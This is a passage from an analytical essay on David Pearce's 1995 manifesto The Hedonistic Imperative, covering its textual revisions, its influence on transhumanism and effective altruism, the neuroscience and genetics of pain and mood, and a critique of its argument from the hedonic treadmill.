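# David Pearce's The Hedonistic Imperative (1995) and the case for abolishing suffering

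## What the manifesto is and how it spread from hedweb.com

*The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), or HI, is a manifesto that the British philosopher David Pearce self-published on the web. Pearce argues that biotechnology can end suffering in all creatures capable of it, that people should use it to do so, and that they eventually will. He expects that in about a thousand years, neither physical pain nor low mood will exist in humans or other animals, and that differences in degree of well-being will motivate them instead. He calls the practical effort to end suffering the abolitionist project, and uses the term "paradise engineering" for the more ambitious aim of designing brains and genomes so that lifelong happiness is the normal state.

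Pearce, born in 1959, won a scholarship to study politics, philosophy and economics at Oxford but never finished the degree. The idea behind HI is older than the text. In an interview with the philosopher Clifford Sosis (2022), *David Pearce on What Is It Like To Be A Philosopher*, he recalls reading in his mid-teens about the brain's pleasure centres. A rat with an electrode there will stimulate itself for days, and the reward does not wear off. Pearce concluded that everyone could be happy all the time, but found that nobody shared his enthusiasm for a life of such direct stimulation, now known as wireheading. He also saw that a creature in constant, uniform bliss would have no reason to do one thing rather than another, because nothing it noticed would change how it felt. His solution, and the most distinctive idea in HI, is a motivational system built on "gradients of bliss", in which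 better and worse would both be pleasant and the difference between them would steer behaviour as pain does now.

Sentience is the capacity for experience, and the experiences that matter here are those that feel good or bad. In his posts on HedWeb (2026), Pearce counts even a millimetre-long worm with 302 neurons as sentient. Utilitarianism is the family of moral views on which the right action is the one with the best consequences for well-being, no matter whose. Pearce holds a version called negative utilitarianism, which gives priority to relieving suffering.

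The hedonic treadmill is the tendency of people to drift back towards their usual mood after good or bad events. HI's examples are lottery winners and newly-weds, whose elation fades. The level they return to is their hedonic set-point. It differs from person to person and is partly inherited, according to the twin studies that Pearce (2017) cites in *Can Biotechnology Abolish Suffering?*. If people always return to an inherited level, then better laws, more money and better luck will not make them happier for long, and a reformer who wants lasting happiness has to change the biology that sets that level. Drugs might do that for as long as a person takes them. Pearce treats them as a stop-gap because germ-line engineering, which means genetic changes to eggs, sperm or embryos, would also change the level for that person's descendants. Hedonic zero is the point at which experience is neither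 pleasant nor unpleasant, and abolition means that no experience ever again falls below it.

### Forecast and plea in one text

HI has four chapters. "How?" sets out the biology, "Why?" makes the moral case, "When?" describes how societies might adopt the programme, and the fourth answers objections. Pearce wrote the second chapter for analytic philosophers, but he tells readers in a prefatory note that even philosophers can skip it. The way he wrote the book helps explain this advice. He told Sosis that he wrote it in about six weeks, after starting to take selegiline, a drug that slows the breakdown of dopamine, and shaking off the melancholy of his youth. Halfway through, he realised that the web would let him address anyone, so he "jazzed it up a bit". The result is uneven, with dense pages on neurotransmitters and the theory of perception beside promises of "magical joy", and Pearce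 now finds the style clotted.

In the introduction, Pearce says he combines "far-fetched utopian advocacy with cold-headed scientific prediction", and the two are hard to separate. He writes that suffering is "destined" to disappear and that the world's last unpleasant experience "will be a precisely dateable event". Yet he also treats whether to adopt the programme as a matter of social policy, which means people might presumably reject it.

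Both can be true if Pearce is predicting how people will choose, as he does in Chapter Three. He lists conditions that must hold, including continued funding for genetic research, an end to the war on drugs and the retreat of religious fundamentalism. He concedes that an anti-scientific theocracy, or a police state with compulsory blood tests for banned substances, could prevent the abolition of suffering, though he calls such fears "almost certainly too alarmist". But a forecast with these conditions is as much about politics as about biology, and "destined" is too strong. Pearce half admits the difficulty at the end of Chapter Two, where he grants that mixing prediction with prescription "is usually a recipe for confusion". Readers have to separate the two themselves, and proof that suffering could end would not establish either that it should end or that it will.

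### How much of it dates from 1995?

Only the parts of HI written in 1995 count as forecasts from that year, and some of the text is later. According to the prefatory note in the PDF edition, which carries the copyright dates 1995 and 2015, only the replies to objections in Chapter Four are newer. That cannot be quite right, because Chapter Three mentions "our 30,000 plus genes". In the mid-1990s geneticists commonly put the human total nearer 100,000, and figures around 30,000 became standard with the draft genome sequences of 2001. The same chapter also describes the size of the illegal drug trade at the turn of the century in the past tense. The reference list in the EA Forum wiki entry *Flourishing futures* dates HI to 1995 but adds "updated 2007".

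Pearce probably revised the early chapters over the years and forgot to say so, or did not think it worth mentioning. The central thesis does not depend on whether he did, but a passage that looks prophetic may be a later addition, so anyone who wants to credit him with a particular prediction needs an early copy of the page.

The abstract has changed more visibly. A copy of Pearce's *The Hedonistic Imperative* that Mutable, a small arts publisher, reposted in January 2021 as its "Manifesto of the Month" appears to preserve the older wording. In it, Pearce offers "a strategy to eradicate suffering in all sentient life" and calls the project "ambitious, implausible, but technically feasible". Part of this wording was circulating by 2006, when Katherine Power quoted the phrase about eradicating suffering in Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering*. The PDF and the home page of HedWeb's *The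 Hedonistic Imperative*, as it stood in June 2026, drop "implausible" and call the project "hugely ambitious but technically feasible". They also present a forecast instead of a strategy, outlining how technology "will abolish" suffering.

The current home page also omits nanotechnology, which both other versions name beside genetic engineering. This revision fits a change in the science. Pearce told Sosis that in 1995 he knew of no way to reach animals in the depths of the sea and was "reduced to invoking" self-replicating nanobots, because the idea of synthetic gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population, was still unknown. No such change explains the removal of "implausible". The introduction and the opening of Chapter One are the same in the PDF and in Mutable's copy, so Pearce made the summary more confident without adding anything to those pages to justify it.

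### From a home page to a movement

Pearce never seriously tried to find a publisher, because he assumed his views were unpublishable and expected the web to make print irrelevant anyway. He posted HI on hedweb.com and built BLTC Research ("Better Living Through Chemistry") around it, a network of websites on mood drugs, genetics, animal welfare and philosophy. Pearce counted 167 of them on his index page in 2026. That number is a poor guide to how many people read the sites, or even to how much writing they contain. For example, BLTC's book catalogue advertises 2,001 titles, but in HedWeb's *Social Media Unsorted Postings* (2025) Pearce summed up 2024 as "One book and 2001 covers".

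Other people also spread Pearce's work. Mutable's editors reprinted the first part of HI, described the whole as "very long and bizarre" and directed readers to the rest. A Spanish translation of his talk *High-Tech Jainism* (2014) came out in 2021, and Brazilian Portuguese and Spanish translations of the Sosis interview followed in 2023. By 2026 there were YouTube videos explaining his ideas in French and Hungarian.

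The clearest trace of HI's influence is the World Transhumanist Association, now called Humanity+, which Pearce founded in 1998 with Nick Bostrom, a Swedish-born philosopher then at the start of his career. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the biological limits of human beings. Bostrom's "A History of Transhumanist Thought" (2005) also names the two of them as founders. Pearce told Sosis, some 24 years after the event, that Bostrom had read HI and emailed him "a few worries and thoughtful objections", and that the Association grew out of the meetings that followed. His account is plausible and does not exaggerate HI's influence. He says Bostrom was always more concerned with existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, and was interested mainly in the gradients of bliss in HI.

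HI may also have influenced the Association's values. Its founding statement, the Transhumanist Declaration, which Pearce quotes in the 2017 collection, advocates "the well-being of all sentience", including non-human animals and any future artificial minds. HI has the same scope, which is wider than a movement for human enhancement needed. Pearce says that he and Bostrom helped to work out the Declaration's principles, though this does not show that the clause came from him.

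The press paid a little attention to HI and Pearce. Power introduced HI to readers of Philosophy Now through the history of anaesthesia. Some nineteenth-century doctors defended the pain of childbirth, and one professor of obstetrics thought it "desirable, salutary". Pearce, who makes the comparison with anaesthesia himself in the abstract, suggests that the belief in necessary emotional pain may one day sound as quaint. In April 2007 the German edition of Vanity Fair ran a piece on him by Ingo Niermann titled "Mehr Rausch für alle", roughly "More highs for everyone". In August 2013 he took part in an edition of BBC Radio 4's Moral Maze on the pursuit of happiness. When Sosis asked whether HI had been an immediate hit, Pearce said that its impact was modest, but that people outside his small circle of friends had noticed his views for the first time.

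Effective altruists, who try to work out from evidence how to do the most good, were a natural audience because many of them already gave weight to animal suffering. Pearce spoke at their EA Global conference in Melbourne in 2015. The EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, lists him as an adviser to three groups: the Organisation for the Prevention of Intense Suffering, the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Qualia Research Institute. These roles show that people who work on suffering know him and are willing to be publicly associated with him, but they don't establish whether HI shaped any of the groups' priorities.

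The best-documented example of a reader Pearce influenced is Magnus Vinding, who edited *Can Biotechnology Abolish Suffering?*. In his preface, Vinding recalls first hearing of Pearce in late 2013, in a YouTube video about transhumanism, and thinking it all sounded "simplistic". He kept reading, and four years later he compiled the book from Pearce essays that were already online. HI is not among them. The book opens with "The Abolitionist Project", a 2007 talk that makes the same case in plainer prose and that Pearce now recommends to newcomers. If Vinding's route is at all typical, many later readers have met the argument without reading the manifesto.

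### The 2026 successor

HedWeb also hosts *The Hedonistic Imperative (2026)*, which is described under its title as "a successor manifesto" and labelled at the end "Version 1.0", with the date May 2026. It has no named author and refers to Pearce in the third person, at one point describing his theory of consciousness as "highly speculative", though a visitor could easily take it for his own revision.

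A chatbot probably wrote the new manifesto, though the evidence comes from transcripts about other documents and does not prove it. On one HedWeb page, a user asks Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for a 2026 successor to Pearce's site on "utopian neuroscience", and Claude returns a finished document in twelve sections. On a second page, the same thing happens with his site on wireheading. Each request is a single sentence. Pearce openly likes the method. In his 2026 posts he thanks a supporter who generated an entire book from one prompt, concedes that the product is "AI slopaganda", and predicts that the quality will soon surpass that of human advocates, himself included.

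The content is another reason not to quote it as Pearce. According to one passage, even a 1% chance that present AI systems have experiences could give them great moral weight, because so many copies are running. But Pearce thinks that AI on ordinary digital computers cannot have a mind. He calls such systems "zombies" and describes his credence that they are subjects of experience as "exceedingly low". The conclusion includes the sentence "The Hedonistic Imperative is not a prediction", which is false of the 1995 text. The figures are also careless. Two billion is first given as the number of people who will have a depressive episode at some time in their lives, and later as the number "currently suffering from depressive disorders".

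The same caution applies to the answers about HI that HedWeb has collected from ChatGPT, though the site labels them as the chatbot's. Pearce gives his own view of the manifesto three decades later in his posts and in an interview by William Joy (2025), *The Hedonistic Imperative: 30 Years On*, which opens with the question of why suffering should take priority over happiness.

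## The claim that suffering can be abolished

In Chapter One of HI, Pearce argues that suffering can be abolished, before he turns to whether it should be. "Ought" implies "can", so nobody has a duty to abolish suffering unless abolition is possible. Pearce is more cautious in this chapter than in his abstract. He calls the plan a "cartoonish prototype", expects specialists to wince at it, and asks readers not to hold the faults of a first blueprint against the goal.

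Pearce starts from evolution. An animal that hurts when it is injured and feels anxious near a predator tends to leave more descendants than one that doesn't, so natural selection has kept these feelings however bad they are for the animal. Good moods fade because of feedback in the brain. Dopamine neurons, for example, have receptors for dopamine and release less of it as it builds up around them. Pearce thinks such feedback would eventually leave most people bored or depressed even in the Garden of Eden. But he doesn't think brains have to work this way. Natural selection works by small steps, each of which has to help an animal survive or reproduce. It could not reach a painless design if the intermediate forms did worse, whereas an engineer can skip those forms.

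### From slow drugs to new genomes

Pearce divides the programme into three stages and ranks them by difficulty, from the relief of pain and cruelty (easiest) to "the architectural subtleties of paradise" (hardest). He labels only the "initial stage" and doesn't mark where the others begin. The techniques are easier to follow in the order he would use them.

Pearce proposes using drugs first, as a stop-gap. His model is iproniazid, which doctors gave to tuberculosis patients at an American sanatorium in the early 1950s. After a few weeks, many patients became unusually happy, and doctors described them as "dancing in the aisles". Iproniazid blocks monoamine oxidase, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, serotonin and noradrenaline, three chemicals that nerve cells use to signal to each other. According to Pearce, most of the patients had not been depressed beforehand, their recovery did not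 explain their mood, and they did not need ever larger doses. If he is right, a drug can lift the mood of people who aren't depressed for long periods. But he cites no trial, and ward anecdotes about people recovering from a deadly disease can't rule out that the patients were simply relieved. He also leaves out that iproniazid damaged some patients' livers, which is why manufacturers withdrew it in the early 1960s.

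Pearce sees an advantage in mood-brighteners that take weeks to work. Cocaine and amphetamines work at once, and the brain adapts to them by changing the number and sensitivity of its receptors, until their long-term effect is nearly the opposite of what users wanted. Fast-acting drugs also encourage bingeing. Nicotine gives only a mild high, but the high arrives about seven seconds after a smoker inhales, and Pearce blames this speed for the addiction. He suggests that crack would be far less of a problem if its rush came ten days after the dose. With a slow mood-brightener, the gradual change in the receptors is itself the benefit, and nobody can get an instant reward by taking more.

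In his 2025 interview with William Joy, Pearce calls the progress of psychiatric drugs over recent decades "disappointing", though drugs were supposed to be the easy part of abolishing suffering. He says that almost half of the depressed people who take medication are "treatment-resistant", and that the theory behind drugs like iproniazid "hasn't delivered reliable mood-enhancement". Because these drugs often fail to bring depressed people up to a normal mood, they are a weak basis for expecting to lift everyone else well above it.

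Pearce would next rebuild the mesolimbic dopamine system, a pathway that runs from the midbrain to the nucleus accumbens and is central to reward and motivation. He wants to add neurons to it and inhibit them less, and he calls a hundredfold increase in a creature's capacity for well-being "modest". He knows that neurons multiplying unchecked would form a tumour, and that researchers link excess stimulation of some dopamine receptors to schizophrenia. He would therefore also raise serotonin function, which he associates with patience, impulse control and affection. His example is MDMA (ecstasy), which releases a great deal of serotonin and makes people feel trusting and loving for a few hours. He wants to make that warmth permanent and combine it with the drive of dopamine.

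Germ-line engineering would then replace the drugs. Parents would choose gene variants associated with hyperthymia, a persistently cheerful temperament without mania. HI passes quickly over the problem of side effects, which Pearce discusses in a later essay, *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012). He describes mice to which researchers gave extra copies of a gene involved in learning. The mice learned better, but they were also more sensitive to pain. A person with the same edit might want a second one to dull the pain, but the second edit could have side effects of its own, and Pearce admits that the complications "soon snowball". Proper trials in humans would take decades because we live so long.

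Pearce's most ambitious step is to redesign what people are happy about. Nerve fibres from the emotional centres reach into the cortex, where they attach feelings to thoughts and perceptions, so people believe that a promotion or a love affair is good in itself. Pearce would let people choose what their feelings attach to. A musician could have richer connections to the areas that process music, and a couple could arrange always to delight in each other. People would be guided by their "second-order desires", which are desires about what to desire. For example, someone who wishes she enjoyed helping strangers more than buying shoes could change herself so that she did.

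The last animals to be treated would be those that no clinic could reach. Pearce compares the task with the eradication of smallpox, though smallpox was a much easier target because it was a single virus that lived only in humans. In his plan, scientists would find the molecular signature of unpleasant experience and then remove it from one species after another, using engineered viruses and self-reproducing microscopic robots with the processing power of supercomputers. He gives no design for the robots and has since turned to gene drives.

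The comparison depends on unpleasantness having a common chemical root. Pearce grants that misery takes countless forms, but he thinks they all get their unpleasantness from a few ancient circuits deep in the brain. If he is right, engineers could alter those circuits and leave the rest of the mind alone. Nobody has found such a root, and without one it is unclear how to get from treating many kinds of suffering to making all of it impossible.

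### How gradients of bliss would work

A creature without pain still needs to avoid damage, and Pearce proposes that gradients of bliss, or differences in how good it feels, would guide it. If a cook rests her hand on a hot pan, leaving it there for another second might have a value of -8 for her, and pulling it away a value of -1. Adding 10 to both makes the values 2 and 9. Both options are now pleasant, but the gap between them is still 7, so she still pulls her hand away. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander explains the idea in the same way in Astral Codex Ten's *Profile* of the Far Out Initiative, a company that Pearce inspired. He writes that if human feeling now runs from -50 to +50, Pearce thinks a life between +50 and +150 would be just as meaningful.

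The arithmetic works only if the options last equally long. Adding a positive constant *c* to the value of each of *n* steps raises the total by *nc*, which is more for a longer option. If a chore feels like -1 at each step, finishing it in one step (total -1) is better than spreading it over three (total -3). If 2 is added to every step, the totals become 1 and 3, so a creature that simply added up its pleasure would prolong a chore like this instead of hurrying to finish it.

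Counting the time saved solves this problem. Suppose the quick worker rests for the two spare steps, which are worth 0 each before the shift. Her total is then still -1, against -3 for the slow worker. After the shift, her total is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, against 3, so the original order returns. Gradients of bliss can therefore work, provided that the creature compares its options over the same stretch of time and remembers what else it could be doing. The length of life is an exception, because death leaves no spare time to count. In that case the shift makes a longer life more attractive, which agrees with Pearce's remark that very happy people have a fierce will to survive.

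One objection is that the lesser of two pleasures would really be a pain. Pearce replies that the lesser of two evils does not become a pleasure when someone chooses it, so the lesser of two delights need not become a pain. This reply depends on a real zero between good and bad feeling, so it would fail if feelings were good or bad only by contrast with one another. Against the idea of contrast, Pearce points to people who have been depressed or in pain all their lives. They have no happy memories for comparison, and it would be cruel to tell them that they don't really suffer.

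It is unclear whether a working brain could replace pain with dips in pleasure. The signal from a burnt hand must be strong enough to interrupt whatever the person is doing, and a slight dip in ecstasy might not be. Pearce suggests rewiring the nerves that signal injury so that they connect to cells that merely produce less pleasure than their neighbours. He also suggests artificial sensors like those of robots, which avoid damage and, he presumes, feel nothing. He gives no evidence that a person with either modification would react in time.

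### Dopamine and the uses of pain

Pearce warned in HI that dopamine is no magic "pleasure molecule", but he still treated the mesolimbic system as the source of pleasure and called its neurons "pleasure cells". Experiments by the neuroscientist Kent Berridge and others point to a sharper division between "wanting" a reward and "liking" it. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine will starve beside food, yet they still lick their lips when an experimenter puts sugar on their tongues. In *The Fate of the Meat World*, a set of slides from 2010 or later, Pearce accepts the distinction. He associates bliss with the brain's mu opioid receptors and motivation with dopamine, and calls the two "intimately linked" but "dissociable".

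This weakens the case for Pearce's original plan. More dopamine neurons might make people want things more without enjoying them more, which is closer to addiction than to happiness. His revised conjecture is to insert extra copies of the opioid receptor into the brain's "hedonic hotspots" and use dopamine for motivation. That fits the evidence better, but it makes the programme's main target the opioid system, on which heroin also acts.

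HI gives no source for its figure of 30,000 to 40,000 reward neurons. Published estimates put the total number of dopamine neurons in the human midbrain at several hundred thousand, though most belong to a neighbouring pathway more involved in movement. The exact number hardly matters, because Pearce's conclusion that "clearly this isn't nearly enough" doesn't follow from it. One dopamine neuron can signal to a very large number of other cells, and nobody has shown that happiness rises with the number of neurons.

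Some people already feel no pain at all because they inherited two copies of the gene SCN9A with mutations that disable Nav1.7, a channel that pain-sensing nerves use to fire. Pearce notes in his slides that this "can lead to risky behaviour", which understates the danger. According to Astral Codex Ten, which gives no figures, most people with the purest forms of congenital insensitivity to pain die in childhood, typically from an injury they didn't notice. These cases don't refute Pearce's proposal to replace pain with gradients of bliss, because these people have lost the warning as well as the hurt, but they do show that a replacement for the warning must be ready before pain is abolished.

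Reducing pain is easier than replacing it, though still hard. Drugs and antibodies against Nav1.7 have failed, according to *CRISPR* (2025), a review for anaesthetists of the gene-editing tool. In mice, however, researchers reduced pain in three different tests, with no side effects, by using a form of CRISPR that lowers a gene's activity without cutting it. García, Shapiro and Campbell (2025), in *Efficient genetic perturbation of murine sensory neurons in vivo using CRISPR/Cas9*, edited the gene for a heat sensor in mice bred for the purpose, and lowered its level in sensory nerve clusters by about 65%. The edited mice took longer to pull away from heat. This is a success for a study of pain relief, but it also suggests that animals without any pain could be slow to avoid injury.

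### Jo Cameron

The case of Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman, has encouraged Pearce's supporters more than any other. She came to doctors' attention at 66, when she needed nothing stronger than paracetamol after a painful hand operation. Habib, Okorokov and colleagues (2019), in *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient with high anandamide*, found that she had hardly felt pain in her life. She was also cheerful, scored zero on questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident.

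They traced this to two genetic differences she had inherited. One is a common variant of the gene FAAH, which makes an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a cannabis-like substance that the body produces. The other is a rare deletion in a neighbouring stretch of DNA, which they named FAAH-OUT. Her blood held 70% more anandamide than the average of four unrelated controls. Her son, who has the deletion but not the common variant, reported being partly insensitive to pain. Her mother and daughter, who don't have the deletion, feel pain normally.

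Follow-up work supports part of this explanation. In *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity*, Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues (2023) copied the deletion into a line of human kidney cells and found that it reduced FAAH activity, measured by the gene's RNA, by about half. This experiment can't show that the reduction is why Cameron feels no pain. The study also compared her skin cells with those of four other people, but she was the only patient.

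Other evidence suggests that the two differences are not enough. A Twitter user searched the UK Biobank, a large health database, for people with the same combination and found several, none of whom had unusual resistance to pain. The check was informal and Astral Codex Ten reports it second-hand, but the question deserves a proper study. The common variant has only a modest effect by itself. Among 923 women who had surgery for breast cancer, the 72 with two copies were less sensitive to cold pain than the others, though not immune to it, according to the review *FAAH rs324420 Polymorphism* (2023). Another review, *Medical Marijuana and Treatment Personalization* (2025), links the variant to differences in susceptibility to addiction and obesity.

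No drug that blocks the FAAH enzyme has reached clinical use, as Mikaeili and colleagues note. In a 2016 trial, one killed a volunteer, apparently through effects unrelated to FAAH. A safer one, from Pfizer, raised anandamide about tenfold but did not meaningfully relieve arthritis pain. Cameron's anandamide was raised by only 70%, so either the anandamide level in her blood is a poor guide to what happens in her nerves, or something else is protecting her.

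Her life is evidence that a life with little suffering is possible, but it is much weaker evidence for Pearce's life animated by degrees of bliss. She taught children with special needs, married twice, raised two children and cries at sad films, so a person can apparently function well with very little distress. But her condition has also harmed her. Habib and colleagues list frequent cuts and burns, some of which she noticed only when she smelled her own flesh, a painless broken wrist, memory lapses and a badly degenerated hip that she said had never hurt. The questionnaires she completed measure symptoms of illness, so her scores of zero show that she wasn't anxious or depressed, but not how happy she was.

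The Far Out Initiative, which Joshua Michael Sparks founded in 2023 with Pearce as director of bioethics, set out to reproduce Cameron's condition through gene therapy for adults and gene editing of livestock. In The Far Out Initiative's *An Update [May/3/2026], Companion to The Paradise Engineering Manifesto and The Correction* (2026), the company abandons that programme. Its reasons include the Pfizer result, the unresolved Biobank finding and the difficulty of getting the genetic material into cells. It also argues that Cameron's brain developed under altered chemistry from the embryo onwards, which no treatment in adulthood can recreate.

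This last argument counts against HI's stop-gaps more than its final goal, because germ-line editing would also act from the embryo stage. The company now plans to use focused ultrasound on four brain circuits that it associates with chronic suffering, while preserving the normal response to real threats. That aim is sensible but falls far short of abolition. The plan is also at a very early stage, and the company was asking donors for $100,000 to keep going for a year. The company still describes Cameron as free of the self-injury found in other pain-insensitive people, which is hard to reconcile with her burns and her hip.

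### Seven conditions and a date

The conditions for adoption in Chapter Three number seven in all, though Pearce says that a complete list is impossible:

1. People go on using chemicals to improve their mood, on a massive scale.
2. An informed minority learns to use them safely, with drugs matched to each person's genes.
3. Societies keep funding genetic engineering and reproductive medicine.
4. Governments give up the war on drugs.
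5. Doctors and drug companies treat more and more everyday unhappiness as illness.
6. Virtual reality lets billions of people live out their fantasies.
7. Secularism and individualism defeat religious fundamentalism, and lifelong well-being becomes a basic human right.

The fifth relies on the profit motive. Pearce imagines drug companies promoting a diagnosis such as "hypo-hedonic disorder", which might bring another 30-40% of the population into treatment. He welcomes this because he thinks those people really are unwell, though critics of the industry would call it a scandal. The sixth, virtual reality, differs from the others because it is not needed for editing genomes. Pearce includes it because he expects that people who can have any experience they like will still get bored and anxious, and will then see that changing their surroundings does not bring lasting happiness.

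At the end of Chapter One's discussion of animals, Pearce predicts that the last unpleasant experience on Earth, perhaps a minor pain in "some (to us) obscure marine invertebrate", will occur well before the year 4000. He thinks abolition by 3000 may be technically feasible but is unlikely in practice, a more cautious view than in his introduction, which allows "the next thousand years or so" for the whole task. He calls the prediction "potentially falsifiable", but it would be very hard to check, because dating the last unpleasant experience requires an instrument that can detect such experiences in every creature on the planet.

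Pearce was no more optimistic in May 2025, when he told Joy that suffering has "at least several centuries left", although he misremembered HI as having predicted its end in "a few centuries". He called the reproductive revolution "stalled" since the case of He Jiankui, the Chinese scientist who announced in 2018 that he had edited the genomes of twin girls. Pearce also said that the old genomes will persist unless all prospective parents everywhere accept germ-line editing. Abolition is therefore an unusually demanding target, because it requires everyone's agreement, which a programme that only reduced suffering would not need. HI never explains how to get that agreement without compulsion.

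Pearce said that the transformer, the design behind today's AI chatbots, had "blindsided" him. HI mentions "silicon" intellectual mentors but places them centuries in the future. Pearce expects AI to help tailor drugs to individuals and to argue for abolition better than he can. AI has not shortened his timetable, because the obstacles he stresses are parents' choices, cheap factory farming and the need for public consent to changing nature, and he doubts that more intelligence will overcome these quickly.

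Pearce's argument that digital computers cannot have minds starts from the binding problem, the question of how the activity of billions of separate nerve cells becomes one unified experience. He thinks only quantum effects in the brain can explain this. An ordinary computer manipulates separate 1s and 0s, and he argues that even if each were a tiny bit of experience, running a program would not combine them into a mind that could feel pain.

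Pearce calls this a minority view and proposes testing it physically by searching for signs of quantum interference in the nervous system. He says that HI does not depend on his theory of consciousness, but he concedes that the abolitionist project as he conceives it "would be transformed" if digital computers can support minds that feel pleasure and pain. The project would then have to cover beings that have no genes or dopamine to alter.

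## The claim that suffering ought to be abolished

In Chapter Two of HI, Pearce gives two arguments for abolishing suffering. One is practical and appeals to what people already want. The other is ethical and would apply even to people who wanted something else.

### The practical argument

Pearce doesn't number his premises, but the practical argument runs like this:

1. People spend much of their time trying to be happy, or less unhappy, whatever they call their goal.
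2. Because of the hedonic treadmill, changing people's circumstances can't make them lastingly happier.
3. Changing the biology of mood can.
4. It is irrational to keep using means that fail when a means that works is available.
5. So people should change the biology of mood, unless there is a moral reason against it.

Premise 1 comes from psychological hedonism, the claim that people are in fact motivated to seek pleasure and avoid displeasure. In Pearce's qualified version, someone who consciously chooses between options takes the one whose prospect feels more satisfying, or less unpleasant, at that moment. This doesn't make everyone selfish. Parents act on the pleasant thought of their children's happiness, and a soldier may find the thought of dying for others more satisfying than that of surviving. Pearce's main evidence is that he has never caught himself choosing the option whose prospect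 pleased him less. He admits that an argument from introspection looks "extremely weak", and he offers the claim as a rule of thumb, not a universal law, but a goal that people pursue only some of the time is still worth pursuing intelligently.

Critics often call psychological hedonism empty because its defenders can say of any action that the agent must have found it more satisfying. Pearce replies that heroin addiction can corrupt even very principled people, which he takes as evidence that their principles always depended on the same reward chemistry. He also imagines people whose bodies obey the laws of physics but whose feelings have no effect on what they do. Such people would often do what they least wanted to do. We don't live like that, so the theory does rule something out.

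Neither answer is decisive. Addiction shows that a strong reward can overpower other motives, not that there are no others, and addicts often crave drugs they no longer enjoy. Pearce doubts that the imagined people's movements would count as actions at all. But if nothing counts as an action unless its prospect pleased the agent, no action could ever refute the theory. However, premise 1 needs much less than the full theory. It needs only the substantive and uncontroversial claim that people spend a lot of time trying to be happy.

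The bigger problem is that being moved by a pleasant thought is different from wanting pleasure. A mother nursing a sick child finds the thought of his recovery pleasant, but she wants the recovery itself. A drug that made her just as happy while he stayed ill would not give her what she wants. The soldier is an even clearer case, since he won't be there to enjoy anything. Changing the biology of mood is therefore a better means only to the goals people pursue in order to feel better.

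### Can better circumstances make people happier?

Pearce's version of premise 2 is that social reform of any conceivable kind "will invariably fail" to overturn the treadmill. In his 2007 talk, he added that there is no evidence that even eternal youth and unlimited wealth would make people much happier, on average, than hunter-gatherers were.

Many psychologists held something close to this view in 1995. The dominant account was Philip Brickman's adaptation theory. As the psychology blog Replication Index (2026) explains it, people judge their lives against their own recent past, so the same life can seem better after a bad year than after a good one. The famous evidence for this theory was *Lottery winners and accident victims* (Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman, 1978), which compared 22 major lottery winners with 22 controls and 29 people paralysed in accidents. The winners were no happier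 than the controls and took less pleasure in everyday events.

This was a very small study. With 22 people in each group, the researchers had the customary 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 0.85 standard deviations, so they could easily have missed a real but moderate gain. They also didn't know how happy the winners had been beforehand. The results for the accident victims contradict the usual summary of the study. *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill* (Diener, Lucas and Scollon, 2006) recalculated the figures and found that the paralysed group was about 0.75 standard deviations less happy than the controls, which most psychologists would call a large effect. Yet in 2007 Pearce was still telling audiences that people are typically no unhappier six months after an accident that causes quadriplegia.

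Twin research gives him better support. In *Happiness is a Stochastic Phenomenon* (1996), Lykken and Tellegen measured well-being in several thousand middle-aged twins. Income, education, social status, marriage and religious commitment each accounted for no more than about 3% of the differences in well-being, whereas genetic variation accounted for 44% to 52%. After retesting smaller groups at intervals of 4.5 and 10 years, they estimated that the heritability of the stable part of well-being approaches 80%.

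But heritability measures how much genes contribute to the differences between people under current conditions, not how far everyone's mood could shift if those conditions changed. Height is highly heritable, yet better nutrition has made whole populations taller. The twin study makes it plausible that changing genes could greatly affect mood (premise 3), but it doesn't show that changing circumstances is ineffective (premise 2).

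Diener and colleagues kept the idea of adaptation but revised it in five ways. Most people's set-point is above neutral, and it differs from person to person. Pleasant feelings, unpleasant feelings and life satisfaction can move in different directions, so there is no single set-point for happiness. Set-points can change, and people differ in how far they adapt to the same event. In a 17-year German panel, 24% of respondents' satisfaction differed significantly between the first five years and the last five, and 9% had moved by about two standard deviations or more.

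The evidence supports HI's example of newly-weds fairly well, because on average the Germans got only a temporary lift from marriage. Bad events often had longer-lasting effects. Widows and widowers took about eight years to recover, and not quite fully. People who lost their jobs or divorced also reported lasting drops in satisfaction. Those certified as 100% disabled ended up 1.20 standard deviations below their earlier level, with little sign of adaptation over an average of seven years. This is a problem for an argument about suffering in particular, because if unemployment and disability make people lastingly less happy, a society that prevents them prevents lasting unhappiness without changing anyone's genes.

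Later research on lotteries also counts against HI's other example. Gardner and Oswald, in *Money and Mental Wellbeing* (2007), studied Britons who had won between £1,000 and £120,000. Two years later, the winners' mental well-being had improved by an average of 1.4 points on the General Health Questionnaire, a 36-point measure of strain and low mood. An analysis of 198 German winners, summarised by the World Database of Happiness, found no significant change in life satisfaction. Among those with larger wins, averaging €31,539, satisfaction was down by 0.28 points on an 11-point scale after 18 months and up by 0.20 in the third year. With more data, Oswald and Winkelmann, in *Lottery Wins and Satisfaction* (2019), found that winning raised people's satisfaction. They studied 342 winners of at least $2,770, according to Newser's *winning the lottery is no curse*, and the effect was larger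 for big wins.

Pearce could fairly reply that most of these studies measure how satisfied people say they are with their lives, whereas he is concerned with how they feel. Diener and colleagues leave open whether moods adapt faster than judgements of satisfaction. But the British questionnaire does include questions about distress. The balance of pleasant over unpleasant feelings also differs widely between countries. On a scale from -5 to +5, it was 2.33 in Canada and 0.33 in Russia in the early 1980s. A country's wealth and respect for human rights strongly predict its average well-being.

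Brickman's original theory would in any case have undermined Pearce's argument. If people judged their lives only against the recent past, a genetically raised mood would soon feel ordinary too, and premise 3 would fail along with social reform. Pearce needs set-points that are biological and differ between people. The revised theory provides them, but it also allows circumstances to move them.

Premise 2 is therefore false as Pearce states it. He could claim instead that no social reform will ever make everyone happy all the time, which is surely true. But people who want to be happier, as in premise 1, haven't failed if they become happier and still have bad days. The argument still supports using biology alongside social reform, and Magnus Vinding says in his preface to the 2017 collection that Pearce favours such a "twin-track approach".

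### Negative utilitarianism and the end of the world

The ethical argument doesn't depend on what people happen to want:

1. Only the reduction of suffering has moral value.
2. Only a change in biology can end suffering for good.
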